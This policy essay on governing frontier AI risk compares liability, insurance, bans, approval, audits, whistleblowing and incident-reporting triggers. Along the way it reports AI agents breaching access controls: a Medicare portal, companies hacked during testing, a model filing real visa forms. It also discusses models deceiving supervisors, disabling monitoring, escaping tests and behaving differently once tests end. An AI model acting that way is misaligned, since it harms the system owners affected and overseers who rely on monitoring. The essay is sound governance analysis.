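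California had a reporting regime, but it did not require a report of the attack because legislators had tied its trigger to physical injury or a very large disaster. The attack therefore does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that reporting laws do not work. A wider trigger might not have helped, though, because it would have depended on people inside the company recognising what they had seen and passing it on. An OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet in May, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. The staff on call in June did know about it, and they let the test continue.

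## What can a law achieve if developers report nothing to a regulator?

Even if a developer tells the state nothing, its victims can sue it, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and its employees can warn people outside. Legislators can strengthen these pressures without creating an office to receive incident reports, as Connecticut did by relying on employees' warnings. But each pressure works only if somebody learns of the danger. The pressures differ in who learns of it and whether they do so before or after the harm.

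### Suing after the harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Much of the theory comes from the economist Steven Shavell, whose *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that help determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better.

Two of them favour liability for frontier AI. Developers know much more about their models than any government agency, and a company facing liability can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. Liability is also cheap to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to supervise every company every year.

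Two considerations favour regulation over liability. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and its victims may never sue. Reports to a regulator would give the state more information and might help victims find out whom to sue, but they wouldn't make the company any more able to pay.

Some kinds of harm are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than others. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems and could investigate. People who fell ill in an engineered epidemic would have much more trouble discovering that a model had helped design the pathogen, let alone which one. A later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), makes a similar point about invisible, odourless carcinogens, whose victims may not know anything is harming them.

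Some harms have no plausible defendant even when the facts are known. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes its model's weights. If rivals learn from the weights and the race to develop AI speeds up, another developer might cut corners and cause a disaster. A court would be unlikely to hold the first company responsible.

### The judgment-proof problem

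Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so society gains if the developer spends $3 million a year on a safeguard that removes the risk. Whether it does so voluntarily depends on what it expects to pay without the safeguard.

| Developer's situation | Expected cost of doing nothing, per year | Buys the $3 million safeguard? |
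|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, and victims always sue successfully | $10 million | Yes |
| Has $1 billion in assets, and victims always sue successfully | $1 million | No |
| Can pay $10 billion, but victims sue successfully one time in four | $2.5 million | No |
| Faces no lawsuits, only a certain fine of $1 million a year for omitting the safeguard | $1 million | No |

The second developer is "judgment-proof", meaning it can't pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that a company treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. A $10 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster would both bankrupt this developer, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent the larger one than the smaller one. In this example, the safeguard is worth buying for the developer only if it has more than $3 billion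 in assets.

If victims often fail to sue, courts can in principle award higher damages to those who do. Under Shavell's rule, the award equals the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. With a one-in-four chance, the award for $10 billion in harm should be $40 billion. But if the third developer has only $10 billion, the larger award adds nothing to its expected cost, which stays at $2.5 million.

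In the fourth case the state detects every omission, so a reporting regime could not improve detection. The developer still saves $2 million a year by paying the fine. Even a perfect reporting regime therefore wouldn't deter the developer if the penalty were small, unless the developer feared for its reputation or expected the authorities to do more than fine it. The fine alone would deter the developer only if it exceeded $3 million, or $12 million if the state caught only one omission in four.

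The choice between strict liability and negligence also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose a different $3 million safeguard only halves the risk, and the developer has $5 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payment from $5 million to $2.5 million, saving less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, if courts require the safeguard, buying it removes the liability and saves the full $5 million in expected payments.

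Negligence can therefore work for some companies that couldn't pay in full, but it requires a court to know which precautions were reasonable. Weil argues that this is a serious weakness for AI, because nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A company could follow every established practice and escape liability, even if better precautions were worth looking for. Strict liability gives it a financial reason to look for them, at least for harm it can afford to pay for.

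The largest developers could pay for a lot of damage. When California enacted SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five Bay Area companies it covered at nearly $5.7 trillion. Paying for a $2 billion cyberattack, twice the damage threshold for catastrophic risk, would not bankrupt the richest of them. But market value is not cash, and a company's shares might collapse after its model caused a disaster. Smaller developers would run out of money much sooner.

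Extinction would leave no one to sue and no court to award damages, so the threat of damages gives a developer no extra reason to avoid it. The company's managers would want to protect their own lives with or without a liability law.

States have started suing AI developers. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability adds little money to a claim against a very large company, but it makes it harder for an executive to treat damages as only the company's problem. The threat of prison under criminal law goes further. Shavell notes that it can influence people who have too little money to be deterred by damages, although imprisonment is also costly for society.

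### Damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for any company to pay for. Since a court could not collect damages after such a disaster, he proposes that courts collect them earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

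His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Each participant receives a hundredth of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm.

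This is an ingenious way to make a developer pay for a catastrophe in advance, but it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with much confidence. If another expert convinced the jury that the probability was 0.002%, each participant's punitive damages would fall from $20 million to $200,000. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury would know more than a regulator who had to decide in advance, because it would have seen how a particular system failed. Many policies do rely on such estimates, but a regulator can often choose a precaution that makes sense across a wide range of them, whereas the jury has to choose a specific amount.

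Weil acknowledges two legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, and the multiple in his example is 200. A legislature could remove the first obstacle, but an ordinary statute might not overcome the second, which comes partly from courts' concern with due process.

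The size of the award also depends on how often near misses reach a court. Weil's aim in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. An award of $2 billion achieves this only if every deployment as dangerous as the drug trial leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion, and the developer may again be unable to pay.

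Courts can punish only the near misses they hear about. If a model escapes its test environment and then stops, nobody is injured, so nobody can bring a claim for compensation in which a court could add punitive damages. Even a victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward.

Large punitive damages could make companies less willing to admit incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the day it made the connection. A company that expected such an admission to cost it $2 billion would have a strong reason to investigate less thoroughly or to settle quietly with the victim. Courts could reduce this incentive by awarding much higher damages against companies that hide an incident, in line with Shavell's argument that damages should be higher for harms that are easy to conceal. But they would still need a way to discover the concealment.

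Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, because a developer may then gamble on never having one. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that liability could lead companies to eliminate the warning signs without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the drug example, a developer might train the system not to deceive patients without changing whatever made it willing to deceive its supervisors. Weil proposes higher damages when preventing the smaller harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This would improve the incentive, but juries would also have to judge how closely the two risks are linked, which is uncertain.

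### Compulsory insurance

A legislature can instead require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. Suppose the developer with $1 billion has to buy $10 billion of cover. If the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims, the premium is $10 million a year without the original safeguard and nothing with it. The developer would therefore save money by spending $3 million on the safeguard.

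This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists. Otherwise, it charges $10 million either way, and the developer gains nothing by being careful. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance can then make a company less careful than it would be with no insurance. An uninsured developer with $1 billion at stake would pay $500,000 for a cheaper safeguard that removed its $1 million expected loss, but a fully insured developer would not, because the insurer bears the loss and can't reward the precaution with a lower premium.

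The premium would still deter some dangerous models. A developer that expected to earn only $5 million a year from such a model would abandon it rather than pay $10 million to insure it.

Insurers normally use past claims to set premiums. For AI catastrophes they would have none, and by the rule of three, a few years without a catastrophe would tell them little about the risk. They would have to inspect the developer's security, read its test results and ask about near misses. An insurer can insist on this by refusing to sell a policy until it is satisfied. The developer would then be reporting to an insurer instead of a regulator, and what one insurer learns may not reach other insurers or the public.

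Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money for the developer to self-insure. He describes this as a hybrid of liability and regulation, and it resembles a licensing system run by private companies. The scheme would need a clear rule on internal use, since a developer might otherwise use a dangerous model internally for months before having to insure it.

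An insurer's incentive to prevent disasters also stops growing once losses reach the policy limit. With a $10 billion limit, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction adds at most $10,000 to a fair premium, the same as an equal chance of a $10 billion accident. Compulsory insurance could make developers much more careful about large accidents, but its premiums cannot reflect how much worse extinction would be.

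Weil rejects nuclear law's version of compulsory insurance as a model for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear power companies could owe after an accident, required them to insure against liability up to that limit, and in effect left the public to bear the rest. If a similar law limited a rich AI developer's liability to $1 billion, it would make the same choice as the developer that had only $1 billion. Weil leaves open whether the arrangement made sense for nuclear plants, but points out that regulators at least know what rules would make them safe. In his view, nobody can yet write such rules for very capable AI models.

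Another option is to let only rich companies build frontier models. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it may exclude companies whose activity is worthwhile. Suppose a developer with $1 billion creates a risk of a $10 billion disaster, and the expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer could not pay for the disaster, but it could easily afford a yearly tax equal to the expected harm. Such a tax would let it operate while charging it for the risk. But to set the tax, the state would have to know how risky each developer's models were, and most of that information would have to come from the developer.

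### Prohibitions

The state can enforce a ban before a disaster happens. If it can stop the conduct or imprison those responsible, it doesn't matter whether the offender could pay for the damage. But enforcement depends on whether anyone outside the company can see a violation.

Outsiders can see some violations fairly easily. A company whose system is hacked can report the attack and has reason to, so a ban on unauthorised access to computers can work without a report from the developer, provided investigators can trace the attack. A very large data centre is also hard to build in secret, so a ban on building one would need little help from AI companies. It would be a crude safety rule, though, because the same computers can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one for millions of customers.

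A ban on models trained with more than a certain number of operations is harder to enforce, because outsiders can estimate the computing power in a building but not reliably how much of it went into a single model. A ban on dangerous capabilities is harder still, because somebody has to test the model, and the developer decides who can do that before release. The release ban that New York dropped had this weakness, since an official could not have judged whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" without evidence from the company that wanted to release it.

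Weil argues that no set of rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. Even that ban would require a way to find out which models exceeded that level. A developer trying to comply would also need to know, and might learn how capable its model was only after training it.

Bans are most useful when the forbidden act leaves evidence outside the company. If it doesn't, a ban may still influence developers who want to obey the law or fear that an employee will expose them. But the company most willing to take the risk is probably also the most willing to hide it.

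### Approval before training or release

Under an approval regime, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority permits it. Such a regime still relies on reporting, even though the authority doesn't need to hear about accidents, because the application is itself a report. It has a trigger (the plan to train or release), required contents, a deadline, and a recipient with the power to refuse. If the developer doesn't apply, the project cannot lawfully go ahead.

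Requiring approval changes the developer's incentives. A company may avoid an investigation and bad publicity by staying silent about an accident. But an applicant gains nothing by staying silent, because it needs approval. If the authority asks for another test, the company has a commercial reason to run it quickly.

The applicant still chooses much of the evidence. It can run ten evaluations and emphasise the eight that went well, so the authority needs the right to see all the results and staff who can recognise what is missing. The authority also has to decide early. If it decides before training, it can review the developer's plans and security, but there is no finished model to test. There is much more evidence just before release, but by then the company's staff may already have been using the model for months. The research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never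 meant for release, so a system that required approval only for releases would not have covered it.

Regulators may also set the wrong standard. Shavell treats their limited knowledge as the main weakness of safety regulation, and Weil adds that they must decide before they can see how a system fails. Approval can also favour established companies, which have more lawyers and evaluation staff than newcomers. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that the company wanted to protect its lead, since stricter rules might hinder competitors. The proposed rules may still be good, but a regulator should be careful about letting the leading companies write the requirements for approval.

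Approval is the only tool in this group that could in principle stop an extinction-level project before it starts, but it also depends most on information from the developer. After granting permission, the authority will not hear about unexpected behaviour unless the permit requires the developer to report it.

### Can outsiders police a published framework?

In theory, journalists, researchers and rival companies can compare a developer's conduct with its frontier AI framework and alert California's attorney general to any discrepancy. They had an early chance to do this when OpenAI released a model in February 2026.

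The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group also alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, which would have violated SB 53.

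OpenAI denied this, saying it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had stated in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

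Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, and thought the relevant documents were unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The breach therefore remained an allegation, though the dispute is well documented.

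The episode shows that outside scrutiny can work to some extent without an incident report. A small group noticed an apparent contradiction within days and got a public explanation from one of the world's largest AI companies.

But nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI, which had written the framework, chosen the risk rating and published the safety report. If it had rated the model one level lower, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Outsiders could compare the documents, but they couldn't examine the internal tests and judgements on which the argument about autonomy depended. They would have even less evidence about a model used only inside a company. Delaney and colleagues cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report's remark that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

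The dispute also gives developers a reason to write less precise frameworks. Leaving out a particular safeguard promised at a particular risk level can embarrass a company, but failing to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to detect. Without some rule for interpreting vague promises, the developer gets the benefit of the doubt about what its own framework means. Courts could discourage vagueness by interpreting an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies.

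The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 also gives the state no authority to review the passages developers redact. Someone who suspects that a developer has not implemented a crucial safeguard may therefore be unable to read the developer's description of it.

Without reports to a regulator, customers can't be expected to pressure developers into reducing catastrophic risks. Shavell explains that when buyers understand a product's dangers, they pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. This works for a water heater that floods the buyer's house. But the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are mostly not the developer's customers, so a customer who likes the product may keep buying it even after reading an alarming safety report.

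Members of the public may try suing developers. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until the company adopts safety measures it has called necessary, including its own published framework. One of the claims is public nuisance. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so private plaintiffs have to rely on older, more general law such as nuisance.

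### Independent audits

An auditor can examine evidence that a developer doesn't publish. If the Midas Project had seen OpenAI's test results, it could have argued about the model's autonomy with much better evidence. But auditors depend on the company for access, and an audit has no effect unless somebody acts on its findings.

People other than regulators can act on an audit. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer without a satisfactory one. Insurers have trouble seeing how careful their customers are, and an audit would solve much of that problem. A court could use an audit as evidence of whether a company had been negligent. A bank or a hospital could require one before buying access to a model. These uses would make an audit such as the one required in Illinois more valuable, even if state officials never read it.

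A company that can choose and pay its auditor will probably not choose the strictest. Shavell's survey suggests a partial remedy with the example of architects who must certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake. An architect who shares liability for a collapse has a reason not to certify an unsafe hotel, and the hotel cannot open without her signature. Legislators could make AI auditors similarly liable for careless reports. But a small audit firm would also be judgment-proof, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe.

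Audits are best at finding safeguards that a company promised and didn't build. They are much less likely to catch a model's sudden escape. An auditor who visits once a year may read about it in the logs months later, if the company kept them.

### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not revealed to the public, an insurer or an auditor. Whistleblower laws make it safer for the employee to disclose it.

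California's law protects fewer whistleblowers than its sponsors first intended. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. When Newsom signed the law, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it covers employees in critical safety roles but not contractors.

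Leaving out contractors matters because they may be among the first outsiders to see a dangerous model. According to Delaney and colleagues, contractors spent three weeks safety-testing GPT-5 before its release. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may also be unprotected, even if she is the first to notice that a model has tampered with its logs. Other employment laws may protect some of these people, but someone deciding whether to risk a career would want more certainty.

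Suppose that only people with legal protection will report a danger, and that each of them who knows about it has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the law protects 20 people who know, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it protects only five, the chance falls to about 41%. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a narrow definition of who is protected can reduce the chance of a report.

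Broad whistleblower protection could encourage people who know little about a model to disclose sensitive security details, and officials would have to sort serious warnings from workplace grievances. These risks support some limit on protection, but they are a better reason to specify where people may take their warnings than to exclude the contractors who test the models.

Even broad whistleblower protection helps only if employees recognise a danger. It would probably not have changed what OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, because they did not think there was anything to report. Employees who do decide to speak to someone outside the company also need a recipient who can use the information. If they tell the attorney general, the state is still receiving reports, though from employees rather than the company.

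### Which tools can do without a regulator's inbox?

| Tool | Information it needs | Who supplies it | Where it can work without reports to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The harm and whose model caused it | Victims, then company records during a lawsuit | Traceable harm that the developer can pay for |
| Punitive damages for near misses | How close a smaller harm came to a catastrophe | Victims and expert witnesses | Near misses with a victim who can identify the developer |
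| Compulsory insurance | How careful the developer is | The developer, to its insurer | Harm below the policy limit, if the insurer can inspect |
| Prohibition | Whether someone has broken the rule | Victims and outside observers, or only the developer | Conduct that leaves evidence outside the company |
| Approval | Evidence that the project is safe enough | The developer, in its application | Nowhere, because the application is a report |
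| Published framework | Whether the developer keeps its promises | Mostly the developer's own publications | Contradictions between published documents |
| Independent audit | Internal records and test results | The developer, to its auditor | Broken promises, if an insurer, court or customer acts on the findings |
| Whistleblower protection | A danger that staff have recognised | Employees | Dangers that company leaders, courts or the press can act on |

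A state could rely mostly on liability to deal with a $2 billion cyberattack by a rich company's model. The victims would notice, investigators would have a reasonable chance of finding the source, and the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance could extend this approach to poorer companies.

Liability is much less suited to an epidemic that a model helped to cause, because the victims might never identify the model and the damages could exceed any company's assets. Liability would still give a rich developer some reason to be careful, but legislators would be unwise to depend on it.

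Only action beforehand helps against extinction or permanent loss of control over a model. An insurer, an auditor or a licensing authority could demand that action, but they would have to learn about the model from the company or its staff. If a law doesn't require reports to a regulator, it must therefore get the information to somebody else who has the power to act on it. An insurer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond its policy, and an auditor usually cannot stop a project. A public authority can have wider responsibilities and stronger powers, but it will still achieve little if the most it can do is fine a developer $1 million for leaving out a $3 million safeguard.

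## What would have to be reported before harm occurs, and would it work?

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta (2026) describe this case in *AI Goes Off Script* and conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. To hear about such events promptly, a state would need a reporting requirement that applies before anyone suffers harm but excludes the many trivial failures that occur in tests.

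### Ten incidents and one set of criteria

Gomez and colleagues have tried to write such criteria. Their eight-step test sorts AI incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for information sharing or practical help ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). They applied it to ten cases, asking at which step it would have escalated each one and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed.

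The test escalated five cases, produced alerts for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events where AI clearly played a part, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a China-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. It also picked out a near miss at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database there in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Little harm followed, but the near-miss step produced an alert because an attacker could have done the same.

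Harm that built up from many small events was harder to classify. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have counted as severe. Under the test, the case was escalated only after a step that groups incidents with a common cause. Even then, Gomez and colleagues write that it never reached the required severity in any one category of harm, so the escalation seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. Grouping matters for catastrophic risk too, because one weakness may cause several small escapes at different companies before it causes a serious one.

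Discarding one of the cases was questionable. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The test discarded this case because AI had not helped cause the attack, but a developer's failure to pass on a warning is one of the things a regulator most needs to know about.

The exercise can't show how many incidents the existing laws miss, because the researchers tested their own criteria on ten cases they chose themselves. Their criticism of the statutes comes from reading them, and it is convincing. Apart from California's deception clause and a partial exception for fundamental rights in the EU, the triggers require confirmed harm. The researchers are slightly too generous to California. They quote a clause on stolen weights that includes property damage, but this wording matches the act's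 whistleblower chapter. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the clause that creates the duty to report requires death or bodily injury.

A reporting rule triggered only by confirmed harm fails when nobody can see the whole chain of events. If a model helps someone make a poison, the developer can see the conversation and the hospital can see the victims, but neither can see both. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reports, since developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to share it.

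### Three conditions for reporting before harm

In their view, an incident should be escalated before any harm occurs if it meets all three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is very likely unless somebody acts, and no single party can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. They say three kinds of event should always qualify: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, model weights being removed from the developer's control, and a developer losing control over a model.

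The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules on infectious disease. A country must notify the organisation of a single case of smallpox or SARS. Its health ministry doesn't have to estimate the chance that the case will start an epidemic or know whether the outbreak was deliberate. Gomez and colleagues also leave intent out of their criteria, so that a developer that finds its weights copied to an unknown server can report the theft without knowing whether the thief is a criminal or a spy.

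Stolen weights fit the three conditions fairly well. The thief can copy them within hours, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer will not see what the thief does with them.

But the second condition is too strict for most other precursors. If one precursor in 1,000 leads to a disaster, any particular one is very unlikely to cause severe harm, so under a literal reading of the condition almost none would have to be reported. The three conditions work better as a test for urgent reports, which officials should read the same day, than for everything an authority should eventually hear about. A law could therefore require urgent reports for a short list of events and a periodic summary of the rest.

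### A sample trigger

Such a law might read as follows:

*A developer must report to the authority within 72 hours after anyone working on a frontier model, including a contractor or outside evaluator, has reasonable grounds to believe that one of these events has occurred in training, evaluation, internal use or release, whether or not it caused harm:*

- *the model bypassed an access control on a computer system that belongs to someone else;*
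- *the model, without authorisation, took administrator-level control of one of the developer's own systems or disabled its monitoring;*
- *a person or a model copied the weights of a frontier model out of the developer's control;*
- *the model gave a user expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, outside an authorised test.*

*The developer must tell the owner of any affected system within the same 72 hours. It must record every other case in which a model acted outside its instructions, and send the authority a summary every three months.*

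*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a harmless event that can be used to test this. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted a real US government form instead of filling in a practice copy. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

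If the form was open to the public, the model did not bypass any access control. It also did not take over a system, copy weights or help with a weapon, so Anthropic would not have owed an urgent report, but would have had to include the event in its next quarterly summary. If Anthropic's staff had noticed the May applications at the time, an official could have read about them in early July and asked whether the test environment still had access to live websites. That might have prevented the August applications.

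The breach of the Australian portal is the alarming event. Assuming the agent got past an access control, the first item would apply even if nobody misused any data, and OpenAI would have had three days to tell the authority and the Australian government. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until its internal investigation was complete. Requiring a short first report as soon as the developer has reasonable grounds to believe a reportable event has occurred would remove the excuse for waiting.

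The trigger includes outside evaluators because of another case that Fischer and Presta describe, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

An engineer can check a log for each item on the list, but California's deception clause depends on a disputable judgement about catastrophic risk.

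The sample still has weaknesses. If an agent persuades an employee of another company to give it a password, a lawyer could argue that the agent used the access control rather than bypassing it. The regulator would need the power to issue guidance on such cases. The quarterly summary is easier to manipulate, because a developer that gives its models very broad instructions will have few departures to record.

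### Who notices, and what they write down

A well-written reporting trigger has no effect if nobody notices the event. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody collects, so legislators who improve only the trigger may create a duty that looks complete but does not work.

Sidhu and colleagues list monitoring among the least settled parts of AI incident governance. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would find more incidents but also raise more false alarms, a trade-off that Sidhu and colleagues treat as an open problem. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a month, ten of which involve a real escape. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 will produce about 1,009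 alerts. Fewer than 1% will be real, and staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too.

What a report must contain depends on what it is for. If it only has to tell officials that something deserves an investigation, a paragraph is enough. If officials want to find the cause, they need logs, permissions and records of who approved the test. Even dates can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's draft form could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a developer switched an agent off on Monday but the passwords it had stolen worked until Friday, the two dates would be four days apart.

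*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, addresses several of these problems. It recommends that laws cover near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, and that they specify which data developers must preserve. Without that data, even an honest company that reports promptly may be unable to explain what happened. The brief also recommends better ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help victims who can see an attack but can't tell whose model is responsible.

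Its recommendation on independent investigations would go furthest beyond current law. After a sufficiently serious incident or near miss, outsiders would investigate what happened, the developer would have to plan a fix, and somebody would check that the developer had carried out the plan and that other companies had learned from the incident. Aviation already has part of this system. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle.

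### Reports before anything has gone wrong

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. The report would explain why this use is safe. Their April 2026 guide covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves autonomously, and an employee or contractor who misuses one. For each, the developer would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

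For a misbehaving model, the means are its abilities, such as its skill at software engineering and at hiding its reasoning. Evidence of motive comes from tests that tempt the model to misbehave and from misbehaviour that staff have seen. Opportunity depends on what the model is permitted to do and how closely the company monitors it. For an insider, the report would compare how much the model helps with how much public models help, describe how the company vets its staff, and state how many people have each level of access.

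This structure lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence. If a model is very good at exploiting software flaws and has permission to change the company's monitoring tools, the regulator can ask the company to withdraw the permission without settling whether the model has any tendency to misuse it. The structure is weakest in assessing motive because, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, a model may behave well during tests and differently afterwards. A reassuring test result therefore deserves less weight than a strict limit on access.

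The proposal also shows how serious the objection about leaks is. A description of a company's defences against insiders would help an insider evade them, so Delaney and colleagues would put that part in a confidential annex for regulators. The most sensitive pages could stay on the company's premises, where officials would read them, much as Illinois will allow for auditors. This would make the regulator's files less of a target for spies. It would also slow officials down, but an incident report rarely needs this level of detail in the first 72 hours.

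### What confidential reports do for aviation

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They file roughly 100,000 reports a year on events such as near collisions, wrong altitudes and confusing instructions.

The reports go to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The software company TinyFish's newsletter *what the evidence list actually defines* describes how reporters are protected. NASA removes the reporter's identity and returns the identification strip without keeping a copy. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations if the person reports within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. Even when it waives a fine, the FAA can still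 put the violation on record.

A similar arrangement could help with the risk of self-incrimination, probably a developer's strongest reason to say as little as possible. A prompt report to a regulator might become evidence in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends safe harbours that protect developers from legal liability arising from their reports, and GovAI would start with pilot schemes. IAPS also suggests that companies joining a voluntary system pay a bond in advance, which they would get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

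A broad safe harbour that protected developers from victims' claims whenever they reported an incident would be a mistake. A reckless company could escape liability by filing a short form, so the threat of liability would be a much weaker deterrent. A narrower rule, modelled on aviation, could waive the state's own fine for an inadvertent breach that the developer reported on time. No one could use the report itself as evidence, but the logs and other records behind it would still be available to a court.

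Removing names from reports would protect AI staff much less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers and colleagues would know who had been on duty.

Aviation's voluntary reporting system also cannot measure how often mistakes happen, because the share that pilots report is unknown. Suppose reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway rise from 40 to 80 in a year. From the count alone, no one can tell whether mistakes doubled or whether there were 400 in both years and pilots reported 10% of them in the first and 20% in the second. Voluntary reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they cannot supply the rate that a precursor calculation needs. The nuclear regulator's mandatory reports come closer to supplying it.

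Mandatory reports would have a milder form of the same problem, hence the worry about false reassurance. A year with few AI incident reports might be a safe year or a year of poor monitoring. An audit could help to tell them apart. Suppose a developer reports 60 events, and an auditor who checks a random sample of its logs finds ten reportable events, six of which the developer had reported. The best estimate is that the developer reports 60% of events and that about 100 occurred. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 230, but an official would still know not to treat 60 as the total.

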